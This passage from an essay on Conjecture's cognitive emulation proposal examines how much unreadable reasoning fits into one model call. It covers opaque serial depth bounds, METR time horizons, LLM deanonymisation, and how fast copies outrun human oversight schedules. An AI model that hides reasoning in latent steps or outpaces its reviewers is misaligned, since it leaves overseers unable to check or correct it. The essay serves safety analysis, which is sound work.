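The experience of Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, supports that view. Tsimerman had the relevant background and had briefly looked for a counterexample of this sort. Tsimerman thought of using larger and larger number systems, but this seemed frightening to attempt and often doesn't work. Sawin explains that there was little encouragement to try because the most natural way of extending the grid gives the same result Erdős got in every number system, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters.

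Still, knowledge of a distant field was necessary, but not sufficient. Daniel Litt suggests that some famous problems stay open because solving them takes ideas from areas that most people working on them don't know. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the expertise of the nine would have found the counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's proof, if they had been looking for one. Nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. On that estimate, a human team could have found the result, and the model combined the team's knowledge in one piece of work.

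According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and people later used another AI tool to improve the writing. If "one shot" means one model call, the disproof counts as a single, enormous reasoning step. A cognitive emulation system should never contain a step that large. It would have to break the work into small steps, one of which would have to suggest looking at number fields.

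### Premises that nobody wrote down

These cases support an argument against treating such steps as human-like. Conjecture required that the human-level description of a CoEm not leak. But if a step takes in a comment about a hook turn and outputs "Melbourne", neither text contains the fact that connects them. Someone who has never heard of hook turns can read both texts and still not follow the step. On this view, broad recall makes a readable step leaky, because a model that knows more can leave out more premises.

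The argument is right about what can happen, but recall doesn't force a model to leave its premises out. When Staab and colleagues told GPT-4 to reason step by step and explain each inference, it mentioned where people make hook turns. The unit distance proof sets out its mathematical premises so fully that Alon and colleagues could simplify and generalise it, but it didn't properly account for where they came from. Wood complained that the model's paper failed to cite closely related earlier work, and noted that readers would assume a human author who did this had never seen that work. Gowers also raises the possibility that the model does a lot of additional thinking behind each step it writes down. He saw no obvious sign that it searched for ideas less efficiently than people do, but he couldn't rule it out. So a developer can get a model to write out many of its premises, but nobody can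 be sure that the list is complete.

Defenders of cognitive emulation also reply that human experts leave out their premises all the time. The best-known evidence comes from chess. In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master did far better than weaker players when the position came from a real game, but the advantage almost disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. Chase and Simon concluded that masters have memorised a very large number of familiar arrangements, not that they have better memories in general. Recognising one of these arrangements can bring a good move to mind before any deliberate analysis starts.

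The comparison is fair in several ways. A master who sees a strong move at once can't list the thousands of games behind it, and nobody calls the master's thinking alien. Both skills also depend on earlier exposure. Masters lose their advantage on random boards, and the models that Balesni and colleagues tested did no better than chance when both facts were new. With online profiles, the clues are alike too. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents web search and summaries of 338 Hacker News users' posts, with direct identifiers removed. The agents correctly named 226 of the users. Lermen and colleagues say that the models use the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise, but far more cheaply. They didn't test investigators on the same profiles, but the claim is plausible, and the hook turn example fits it.

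The comparison is weaker for breadth. A master's patterns all come from one game, and other masters have learned much the same ones, so a colleague can usually supply the missing reason for an odd-looking move. A model may rely on Australian traffic rules in one step and class field theory in the next, and no single colleague knows both. A supervisor who sees only the answer can't even tell which expert to ask.

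A chess master's recognition is also a poor analogy for latent chains of facts. The master recognises a pattern and then analyses the position, often in a way they can describe afterwards. Someone who worked out the lanthanum question would think of 57, then 1957, then Camus, and could describe those steps. A model that answers "7" at once may have gone through the same facts but leaves no readable record.

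People also know roughly where a chess master's skill ends, and don't expect it to extend to fishing quotas. Yang and colleagues found that a model can join two facts 80% of the time when the link between them is a country, but only 5% of the time when the link is a year. A supervisor would have much more trouble predicting this gap. A person who knew the facts would hardly notice the difference between the two cases, so the supervisor's long experience with how human reasoning fails wouldn't help them anticipate it.

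A missing premise matters less in practice when the input gives people something to look up. An intern who had never heard of a hook turn could search for the phrase and connect it to Melbourne within a minute, so the model has only saved a look-up that a person could have made. Nothing in Erdős's problem points to number theory, so the same intern wouldn't know what to look up, even with a library available. If a system keeps to steps whose inputs name the facts they need, such as checking a lease against a particular statute, it can use a model with enormous recall and still do work that a person could follow. Steps that require the model to come up with a connection are much harder to keep within what a person could follow, even when the prompt is only a line long.

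## How much human work fits into one model call

A one-line prompt can start a large amount of work. Erdős's unit distance problem can be stated in a sentence, and OpenAI's model may have disproved the conjecture in a single call. Cognitive emulation needs small steps, so its developers would have to define "small" by something other than the length of the prompt.

Part of the worry about language models is that they do hours of human work in seconds. But people use "fast" for four different quantities, and a model call can be large on one and small on another.

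### Four quantities behind "fast"

Clock time is a poor measure of how big a reasoning step is, because it depends on the speed of the computer. A model that writes 20,000 tokens in one call, at 100 tokens a second, takes 200 seconds. The reply is about 15,000 words long, and someone speaking at 150 words a minute would need 100 minutes to say it, so the model is about 30 times as fast as a person talking. On a computer that produced 10 tokens a second, the same model would take about 33 minutes to write the same reply with identical reasoning.

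Human-time equivalent is how long a skilled person would need for the same work. The time it takes to speak the output is a bad estimate of this. A good storyteller might improvise 15,000 words in little more than 100 minutes, but a mathematician might need months to produce a new proof of the same length. Much of the work can also be in reading the input. If a model takes in a 15,000-word contract and replies only with the number of the clause on subletting, it writes a couple of tokens, but a person might need an hour of reading to give the same answer.

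Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each operation needs the result of the previous one. Ten people can search ten rooms at once, but they can't divide up a treasure hunt in which each clue leads to the next.

Total computation counts every operation, whether or not it has to wait for another. A common rule of thumb is two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A model with 27 billion weights would do about 54 billion operations per token and around a million billion for the 20,000-token reply, most of them in parallel.

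### METR's time horizon

The best-known measurements of human-time equivalent come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In its original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, then had models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

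METR finds the horizon by fitting a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 50% when t equals h. If h is 27 hours and β is 1 (chosen for easy arithmetic), the model should complete 90% of three-hour tasks and 10% of 243-hour tasks.

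The longest horizon in METR's latest results is also 27 hours, reached by public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Models do less well on work that needs judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

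METR's 27-hour figure applies to whole agent runs, not single reasoning steps. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly and lets it run commands, see the results and decide what to do next. If a 27-hour task took 500 calls, each call would do about three minutes of human work on average. Individual calls could differ greatly, because one might only list the files in a folder while another finds a bug that would have taken a programmer most of a day to find. A long horizon is therefore compatible with small steps or large ones. It does show how much a system can do in total, which matters for the third premise of the argument for cognitive emulation, since small steps can add up to a very capable system.

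Human time is a rough measure of a task's length. METR averages the times of successful human attempts, and uses an estimate when nobody succeeded. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation.

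The standard analysis assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. Typical difficulty did rise steadily over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Many sensible steps for a cognitive emulation system, such as summarising a complaint or checking a clause in a lease, probably fall within that range.

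### An expert's day of physics

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a test in theoretical physics, gives a better sense of how much work goes into a given amount of text. It contains 50 unpublished calculations from current research. A world expert in the right specialty could do a typical one in about a day or less without AI. The problems apply known techniques to new cases, and none is a famous open question. One problem is to find the four-dimensional equivalent of a published five-dimensional calculation about black strings, which are relatives of black holes.

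GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent with web search and code execution, got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of $2.33. The problem it missed gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it, and none of the five agents tested solved it. Several of Astra's other answers also seemed wrong at first, but when the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions and confirmed that Astra's answers were all correct.

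Astra wrote about 18,400 tokens per problem, close to the 20,000 in the example above. At 100 tokens a second, that would be about three minutes of writing for up to a day of expert work. This took more than one call, since an agent that runs a script and then uses the result needs at least two. Astra's input was about 730,000 tokens per problem, 92% of it cached, presumably mostly earlier text that the agent sent again with each new call. As a rough illustration, if we guess that the average call carried 50,000 tokens of input, there would have been about 15 calls per problem, each covering perhaps half an hour of the expert's day. The scripts also did some of the work, and people can read them like any other code.

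Tokens don't convert to human time at a fixed rate. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the same problems and wrote nearly eight times as much as Astra. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 and wrote 25 times as much. Limiting every model to the same number of tokens would therefore allow some of them to do far more work than others.

The human time a problem takes also depends on who solves it. The black string problem took one of the original calculation's authors about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimate that, before modern agents, only a few other experts could have solved it, and that they would have needed several days. Some of that time goes on finding and understanding earlier papers, which a model may not have to do. Astra still solved 46 of the problems without web search, and Chandra and colleagues conclude that leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. A model's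 step can therefore replace a day of an expert's work without containing a day's worth of reasoning, because the expert spends some of that day reading.

### Counting the operations that nobody can read

Human-time equivalent also doesn't show where the reasoning happens. A model may write out every inference, or it may do the important part inside a forward pass, where people can't follow it. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind calculate the longest chain of hidden reasoning that a model's design allows.

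They start by breaking a calculation down into a circuit of simple operations, each of which takes one or two numbers. The depth of the circuit is the number of operations on the longest path from input to output. Different circuits can give the same results, so they define the depth of a neural network as that of the shallowest circuit, within a limit on size, that computes the same function f:

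Depth(f) = the minimum, over allowed circuits, of the length of the longest path

Next they mark the points that people can interpret, such as the prompt and each token the model writes. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between these points. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the depth.

Their worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

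- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then replaces the result with zero if it is negative. That is 2 operations in a row, and all four units can do them at once.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1), adds them up (2) and replaces a negative result with zero (1), which makes 4. The addition counts as 2 because the unit can add the numbers in two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums.
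- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them up (2), which makes 3.

The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network does 47 operations, so serial depth is much smaller than total computation even in a network this small. With 1,024 units in each hidden layer, it would need about 2.1 million operations, some 45,000 times as many, but the depth would rise only to 25.

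Brown-Cohen and colleagues also calculated bounds for Google's Gemma 3 family of language models, using the longest text each model can handle. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 |

For a standard language model, the bound on depth grows as O(L(log T + log D)), where L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens in the text, and D is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. The O means that depth grows no faster than the expression in brackets, apart from a constant factor. The logarithms appear because each layer sums across D numbers and up to T tokens, and adding in pairs reduces a thousand numbers to one in ten rounds. The layers must run one after another, so their depths add up.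 Doubling the length of the text adds 8 to the bound for the smallest Gemma model and 20 for the largest.

In Ryan Greenblatt's experiment, filler gave the models much more total computation to use before answering, but almost no more serial depth. The stronger models still improved, so a model can apparently do more hidden reasoning just by doing more computation in parallel.

There should still be limits to how much work fits into one call. Complexity theorists believe that some problems, including certain kinds of planning, can't be solved quickly no matter how many operations run at once. To solve a large problem of this kind, a model of limited depth would have to write out some of its reasoning, which gives people a chance to read it.

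Some designs would remove that chance. A recurrent model passes hidden numbers directly from one token's calculation to the next, so a chain of hidden operations can span the whole text. Its depth grows as O((L + T) log D), in proportion to the number of tokens instead of their logarithm. A chain of thought made of internal numbers that nobody can read has a similar effect. If a model takes 1,000 such steps before it answers, its opaque depth is about 1,000 times that of a single forward pass. If a hidden memory carries over from one call to the next, L, T and D no longer limit the depth.

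### The lookup table

The limit on circuit size closes a loophole. In principle, a computer could replace any model with a table that lists every possible input and the right output for each. Finding the correct row takes very few operations in sequence. A model that reasoned secretly for millions of steps would then count as shallow, simply because a table with the same answers could exist. (Philosophers use a similar table to ask whether behaving intelligently is enough for thinking.)

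With just 300 yes-or-no inputs, such a table would have 2^300 rows, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore allow only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters, S, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power such as S² or S³. A table that doubles in size with every extra input soon exceeds any such power. They acknowledge that other unnatural circuits might still meet this limit, and suggest that anyone who uses the measure for real decisions should perhaps count only circuits that experts consider reasonable.

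*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) refines the definition. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where they work, posted an earlier version on its blog in September 2026. "Polynomial" describes how something grows, so it means little for a single network of fixed size. They replaced it with a cap of 10^26 operations and let each operation be any function of two 32-bit numbers, so several simple operations can merge into one. Under these rules, the depth of Gemma 3 1B is at most 1,954, less than half the earlier bound for the same model. A depth figure is therefore meaningless without its counting rules. For models with secret designs, Sheffield and colleagues suggest giving depth as a multiple of a public model's.

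Their main change is to the definition of "readable", which Brown-Cohen and colleagues left partly to judgement. In the new version, a token counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, and if the developers haven't added new symbols without a human meaning or retrained the model to use its tokens as a code for something else. Developers can check all this before they train a model. However, a chain of thought that drifts into gibberish during ordinary training still counts as readable. A low figure therefore means that a model can work out only a limited amount without writing anything, but people may still be unable to follow what it writes.

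The measure can also overstate depth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes out as unusually deep, mainly because each of its layers repeats a minor adjustment many times. Each adjustment involves only 16 numbers, far too few for any sophisticated reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues treat the result as a flaw in their definition.

The most important consequence for step size is that a long readable reply has no more opaque serial depth than a single forward pass at full length. A model could write 20,000 tokens, store notes as text and exchange written messages with other models without increasing this depth, because every token is a readable point that interrupts the hidden reasoning. Summarising a complaint and disproving a famous conjecture could therefore involve the same depth. Opaque serial depth limits the longest stretch of reasoning between readable points, and a single call can contain thousands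 of those stretches.

It doesn't cover total hidden computation either. Sheffield and colleagues propose tracking that separately, because a swarm of models exchanging hidden numbers could do far more unreadable work than one model without a correspondingly large increase in depth.

### A hundred steps in half a second

People also do a lot of hidden computation. In *Connectionist Models and Their Properties* (1982), the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that nerve cells take a few milliseconds to respond, while people can perceive complex things in a few hundred. If each cell takes 5 milliseconds and a person recognises a face in half a second, there is only time for 100 cells to respond one after another, so the brain must do a great deal at once.

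This 100-step limit and the figures for Gemma 3 1B use units that are too different to show that the model reasons 20 or 45 times as deeply as a person does at a glance. An operation in one of these circuits combines two numbers, whereas a nerve cell can combine signals from thousands of other cells in one step. A circuit would need 13 rounds of adding in pairs to sum 8,000 signals.

Counting whole sums is a little fairer. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that each of the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B does six large sums in succession, or 156 in total. That is in the same range as 100, though this may be a coincidence. Nerve cells do more than add, and the timing of their signals matters in ways that have no equivalent in a forward pass.

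The 100-step limit also applies only to fast perception. A lawyer who thinks silently about a lease for half an hour has time for 360,000 steps of 5 milliseconds each, whereas a standard language model has to produce a token after every pass. The hidden part of a model's reasoning therefore looks short next to a person's when measured only in serial steps. Anything superhuman about a single pass probably comes from how much the model can recall and compute in parallel.

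### Which quantity should limit a step

A limit on step size should use human-time equivalent, because the second premise of the argument for cognitive emulation is about steps that people could take themselves, and human-time equivalent is the only one of the four quantities that refers to people. A limit on clock time would let the same model do more work on a faster chip. A limit on total computation would favour small models whether or not their steps were easier to follow.

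The time limit has to specify the person and the materials they can use, such as half an hour for a tenancy lawyer with the statute open. Half an hour for an unspecified expert is too vague to be usable, as the black string problem shows. The limit also has to include the time the person would spend reading the input. Otherwise a model could do an hour's worth of reading, reply with only a clause number, and still be within the limit.

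Developers can't tell how long a model call's work would take a person while the call is running. They would have to time people on a sample of steps, much as METR does with whole tasks, and use the lengths of the input and output as a rough warning sign between those timings. Fithian's result suggests that steps of 5 and 25 human minutes would differ little in difficulty for the model, so developers would be fairly free to choose the length that suits the people who have to check the steps.

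Opaque serial depth needs a separate limit because the time a task takes a person doesn't change when the model's design does. If a developer replaced a model's written reasoning with 1,000 rounds of hidden reasoning, the lease would still take a lawyer half an hour, but the longest stretch of reasoning that nobody could read would be about a thousand times longer. Neither limit deals well with useful ideas from distant fields. A model might recall such an idea in a single forward pass, while a person could take anywhere from a second to a decade to think of it.

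## Whether speed or stored knowledge can change the kind of thinking

A model running on a slower chip writes the same reply by the same reasoning, which suggests that speed doesn't affect the kind of thinking a step involves. Stored knowledge does seem to affect it, since a model that has stored an answer doesn't have to work it out. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about both long before language models existed, mostly to decide whether machines could think at all. Cognitive emulation raises the narrower question of whether a machine's thinking is similar enough to a person's that people can apply their experience of one another to it.

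### A slow, wrong sum

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about 30 seconds, the interrogator receives the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low. A computer that answered correctly at once would probably give itself away. Conversely, Turing wrote that a man pretending to be a machine would fail because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic.

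A machine can easily hide its speed. It can add numbers in a millionth of a second, change a digit of the answer and wait half a minute before replying, but the wait doesn't change how it added them. Developers who worried only about a CoEm's response time could fit it with a timer, but this wouldn't help if the system spent the half-minute trying ten thousand other answers.

Turing described a digital computer as a machine that does what a human clerk could do with a book of rules and unlimited paper, with the machine's store replacing the paper. Any such computer can imitate any other, given enough storage and time. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, planned in the nineteenth century but never finished, was therefore equivalent in principle to the electronic computer at Manchester, though about 100 times slower. To do well in the imitation game, a computer would need enough storage, enough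 speed and the right program. Turing guessed that a billion bits of storage would do, which is close to Landauer's later estimate of what a person retains over a lifetime. Once a computer has enough storage and speed, whether it behaves like a person depends only on its program.

Turing also raised the objection that a machine might lose the game unfairly because what it does, though it deserves to be called thinking, is very different from what a person does. He considered this objection very strong, but thought it need not worry anybody if a machine does pass. It should still worry the developers of a CoEm, because a machine could imitate a person's replies without having anything like a person's reasons for them. An alien kind of thinking would still answer Turing's question, but Conjecture's safety argument depends on the thinking not being alien.

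### A dog's mind at high speed

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, suggests that changing a mind's speed does not change what kind of mind it is. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at a human insight. He evidently thought not, unless someone cleverly rewired it first. He called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman". Strong superhumanity would take more than speed, though he found it hard to say what. He also imagined a human-equivalent mind that would think slowly because its hardware was weak.

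The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter. Bostrom's third category, collective superintelligence, is a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group. Many fast copies of a CoEm might qualify as both a speed and a collective superintelligence, even if Conjecture succeeded in ruling out superhuman quality.

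The dog comparison is imperfect because dogs don't write anything down. In a thousand years, humans developed better ways of calculating and experimenting, and people now think with these methods. A commenter on Conjecture's proposal remarked that if we could look into Einstein's mind without knowing any classical mechanics, we would understand nothing. A mind could therefore keep its basic human design but become unintelligible to people who hadn't had as much time to learn.

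Vinge thought that speed could be dangerous. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do, so that one year for the prisoner is 32 seconds for the captors. He had little doubt that, within some years of their own time, the prisoner could come up with helpful advice that would incidentally set them free. The prisoner has an ordinary human mind, so human-like thinking can still produce results outside the range people are used to.

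The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in his 1987 essay "Fast Thinking" that speed is part of intelligence. He was responding to John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. Dennett reasoned that an intelligent creature has to keep up with a changing world. For example, someone who needed an hour to recognise a red light couldn't drive, however sound their reasoning.

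How fast a mind needs to be depends on the task. A correspondence chess player can take three days over a move and still be thinking, and the slow driver would manage if the traffic slowed down enough. Dennett's argument supports a minimum speed for each setting, but it doesn't show that a mind a thousand times faster than the minimum has a different kind of intelligence.

Great speed changes which methods are worth using. A person who can consider perhaps one chess position a second has to choose carefully which ones to look at. Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second, so it could be much less selective. In three minutes it could examine 36 billion positions, which would take the person more than 1,100 years. Similarly, even a crude robot arm can do remarkable things if its controller corrects it every millisecond.

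A fast language model could write 500 drafts of a letter and keep the best one, while a person would write one and revise it. Each draft might be a human-like step, but people don't write letters that way. This seems to be the strongest argument that speed matters to the kind of thinking. Running a method faster doesn't change the method, but speed gives developers a reason to replace human methods with ones that are practical only for a fast machine.

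### Intelligence by lookup

The best-known argument about storage is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagined programmers who list every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, it narrows the list again. Block concluded that the machine had no intelligence of its own, because its replies always make sense only as a result of thinking the programmers did in advance.

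A person might fool an interrogator by luck, or because the questions were easy. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation of a psychiatrist, about 200 lines of BASIC, picked out words such as "father" and returned stock replies. It was convincing enough that his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, but anyone who set out to test it would soon have exposed it. Block therefore considered a stricter definition of intelligence, as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks. His lookup machine meets even this definition. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing behind it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

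The main reply, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, is that the machine lacks intelligence, but that its use of language shows this and its inner workings are irrelevant. If so, a good enough test of behaviour would reveal the lack. For instance, a tester could ask about this morning's news, which happened after the programmers finished their list. Block's defenders could answer that the programmers might have guessed the news correctly, because the thought experiment allows them unlimited foresight.

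Another reply is that the list would be impossibly large, like the lookup tables that Google DeepMind's definition of opaque serial depth excludes. Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle, so its size doesn't refute his view of what intelligence is. But the size does mean that any real system that can answer such a wide range of questions must be doing more than looking up whole conversations.

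Language models are real systems of this sort. Even the largest with published weights could hold only a few trillion bits, and small models have combined an invented fact with a real one to reach answers they could not have stored. But the answer to a single step, such as judging a clause in a lease, may well be in the weights, so Block's argument is a much bigger problem for single steps than for whole models. Stored knowledge can replace the reasoning in a step without changing the output, but extra speed alone can't.

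Block thought that some differences in how minds work don't matter to whether they are intelligent. He imagined Martians who behave just as people do, but whose minds psychologists find to work by very different mechanisms. The difference might be like that between a machine that draws inferences directly from English sentences and one that first translates them into an artificial language. Block thought it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that the Martians weren't intelligent.

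The Martians would also make excellent CoEms. By assumption they behave like people in every situation, including those that have never come up, so they would fail in the ways people fail. Real developers can't make that assumption. After watching a system handle ten thousand leases well, they would still have to guess how it would handle the next unusual one. Human experience is a decent basis for the guess if the system reaches its verdicts for human reasons, but not if it only remembers them. This is probably the best case for Conjecture's slogan about being good at chess for the same reasons as people.

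### Replacing one person, then a thousand

Speed and knowledge both bear on what might be called the swap test, Conjecture's requirement that CoEms be able to replace the people in any scheme without much changing how the scheme behaves. Conjecture called this a good litmus test of whether developers were building CoEms or "just slightly fancier unaligned AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

The easy case is a CoEm that does one person's work at normal human speed. Suppose a tenants' advice office replaces one of its lawyers with a CoEm that spends half an hour on each lease. Only the CoEm's recall could cause a problem, and recall is mostly helpful in an advice office.

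Some schemes, however, rely on what people don't know. A journal that sends out papers without the authors' names relies on reviewers not recognising who wrote them, and a court may want jurors who haven't read newspaper coverage of the case. A model that can place a writer in Melbourne from a remark about a hook turn might recognise an anonymous author from similar clues. The swap test can therefore fail because of knowledge alone, even when one CoEm replaces one person at the same speed.

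The numbers grow quickly with more copies and higher speeds.

| Copies | Speed | Thinking time per copy in a week | Total thinking time in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | 1 week | 1 week |
| 1,000 | normal | 1 week | 19 years |
| 1,000 | 1,000 times normal | 19 years | 19,000 years |
| 1 | 1,000,000 times normal | 19,000 years | 19,000 years |

These are years of thinking around the clock. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would need about 84,000 years to match the hours the thousand fast copies work in one week.

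A thousand copies at normal speed resemble a large firm whose staff never stop working. People have plenty of experience with large firms, but not all of it is encouraging. One commenter under Conjecture's post doubted that people know how to build a company whose most powerful leaders don't behave like Hollywood villains. Another replied that food companies, at least, no longer routinely and knowingly put poisonous additives in food, as they did in Victorian times. A firm can behave badly even when its staff are ordinary people, so a group of CoEms could behave badly even if each one were human-like.

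At a thousand times normal speed, the swap breaks the scheme for a simpler reason. Most schemes run to a human timetable. If an outside panel reviews a laboratory's safety once a year, a laboratory running a thousand times faster will do a thousand years of work between reviews. To keep the original ratio, the panel would have to meet about every nine hours and review a year's worth of work each time. Notice periods and court appeals would also be too slow. Even if the CoEms reasoned exactly as people do, the swap would still fail because everyone else works at normal speed.

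Someone at Conjecture had apparently described the proposal to one commenter as a human-level system, built somewhat like a person, that is safe to run at human speed. The commenter replied that anyone who wants one human working at human speed can hire one. But running a thousand at a thousand times normal speed, the commenter argued, creates "some completely different AI system" with its own optimisation pressures, and someone would have to align that whole system with what people want.

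The comment doesn't explain where these pressures would come from, but one source could be how the system assigns work. If it gives more work to the copies that get results, and the other copies imitate them, methods that work will spread whether or not anyone approves of them. Each copy also has the equivalent of 19 years a week to refine those methods. The group could come to behave in ways its designers never intended, even if every copy reasons in a human-like way.

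The dilemma skips a useful middle case, in which many copies run at normal speed. A thousand copies would provide 19 years of thinking every week, in a form that people already know something about. The commenter argued that one human-level mind at human speed can't solve alignment, since otherwise a single researcher could. That may be true, but it shows little about what a thousand could do together.

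The commenter's objection looks right for the thousandfold speed-up, and Conjecture came close to conceding it. In a footnote to the proposal, Conjecture denies that people would be robust to "100000 years" of recursive self-improvement, in which a mind repeatedly makes itself more capable. A thousand copies running at a thousand times normal speed would do 100,000 years of thinking in just over five weeks. Vinge expected a human-like mind running at a million times normal speed to burn out within a few weeks of outside time, after tens of thousands of years of its own. Both were guessing, because no human mind has ever been that old, and this lack of experience is a problem for an argument that relies on familiarity.

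Total thinking time also hides a difference between speed and copies. Copies can't share out work in which each part depends on the part before it. If a fraction s of a job is like this and n copies divide the rest perfectly, the job gets faster by a factor known as Amdahl's law:

Speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / n)

If a tenth of a project must be done in sequence, a thousand copies of a system working at normal speed would finish it only about 9.9 times faster than one copy, so a ten-year project would still take about a year. One copy running at a thousand times normal speed would finish it in under four days, unless it had to wait for experiments or deliveries. A limit on speed would therefore do more than a limit on copies to keep a system within human experience.

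### What von Neumann could not invent

The von Neumann limit that Connor Leahy set in the Clearer Thinking interview works as a reply to the thousandfold objection. Leahy wanted the limit because he expected some technologies to be extremely dangerous and beyond what von Neumann could invent. Even if the fast copies together formed a different system from one person, the limit would cap what they could invent.

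A limit on what each copy can do doesn't hold the whole group to that limit. Von Neumann died at 53, and a large group can easily do more than one man could in 53 years. Leahy's own example of work done in human-sized steps was a computer, and nobody could have taken all those steps in one lifetime. In a week, the thousand fast copies would work as many hours as about 2,100 people do in 40-year careers.

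If von Neumann has unlimited time, the ceiling excludes almost nothing a computer could work out. Turing's clerk, with a rule book and enough paper, can carry out any calculation a digital computer can, including a language model's forward passes. At ten seconds per operation, one person working by hand would need about 17,000 years to produce one token from a model with 27 billion weights. The thousand fast copies could split most of the work and produce roughly one token a week.

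People computing a model's output by hand would only be multiplying and adding, and none of them would need to understand the result. If the weights belonged to a superhuman model, they would slowly be writing out superhuman reasoning in steps that any schoolchild could do. This is the Chinese room with many people instead of one. It also shows what is right about Dennett's emphasis on speed, because a superhuman mind that produces about a word a week is no threat to anybody, but it might be at a hundred tokens a second.

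The copies could design a better AI and run it on a computer, as human researchers do, rather than do the work by hand. Bostrom likewise argued that any of his three kinds of superintelligence could, given time, develop the technology to create the others. So a system that stayed within human methods could still lead to one that used other methods.

AIs under the von Neumann ceiling could also do great harm. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Leahy said that a thousand von Neumanns without a conscience could probably destroy the world, or at least start a third world war. Greenberg suggested that the group could plausibly make a billion dollars, use it to create 100,000 more minds like their own, and build an army of drones. None of this requires an invention beyond von Neumann's abilities.

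Leahy's defence was that a CoEm does nothing until someone directs it, so its safety depends partly on the user. He acknowledged that the bounds would no longer hold if someone put a CoEm inside a program that kept prompting it to continue, like the early agent AutoGPT, and told it to build nanotechnology. He also expected that breaking the safety guarantees would often make a system stronger. Limits on speed and the number of copies may be especially tempting to break, because a user can exceed them just by buying more computers.

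The ceiling would be more useful if it included numbers. Another commenter under Conjecture's post suggested a version simple enough for legislation, under which an AI could do only what you could pay an employee to do. But a rich enough customer can pay a thousand employees for 19 years, so a workable rule would have to specify the team and the time, such as ten tenancy lawyers for a month. It would also need a speed limit, so that the system couldn't do the lawyers' month of work in a few minutes.

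Such a rule would make the swap test fairly concrete and keep the system far from the 19,000-year weeks that nobody has experienced. But it would not distinguish verdicts the model worked out from verdicts it remembered, because the same lease takes the lawyer half an hour in both cases.

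## Whether models reach answers by human methods

Researchers have to examine the calculation behind a step to tell whether a model used a human method, because neither the time the step takes nor the answer it reaches can show this. They need the same evidence to judge whether a CoEm meets Leahy's revised criterion, which is that it should solve problems the way people do.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that models learn their own strategies during training, in a form their developers can't read. Researchers have since read some of these strategies.

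### Tracing a calculation

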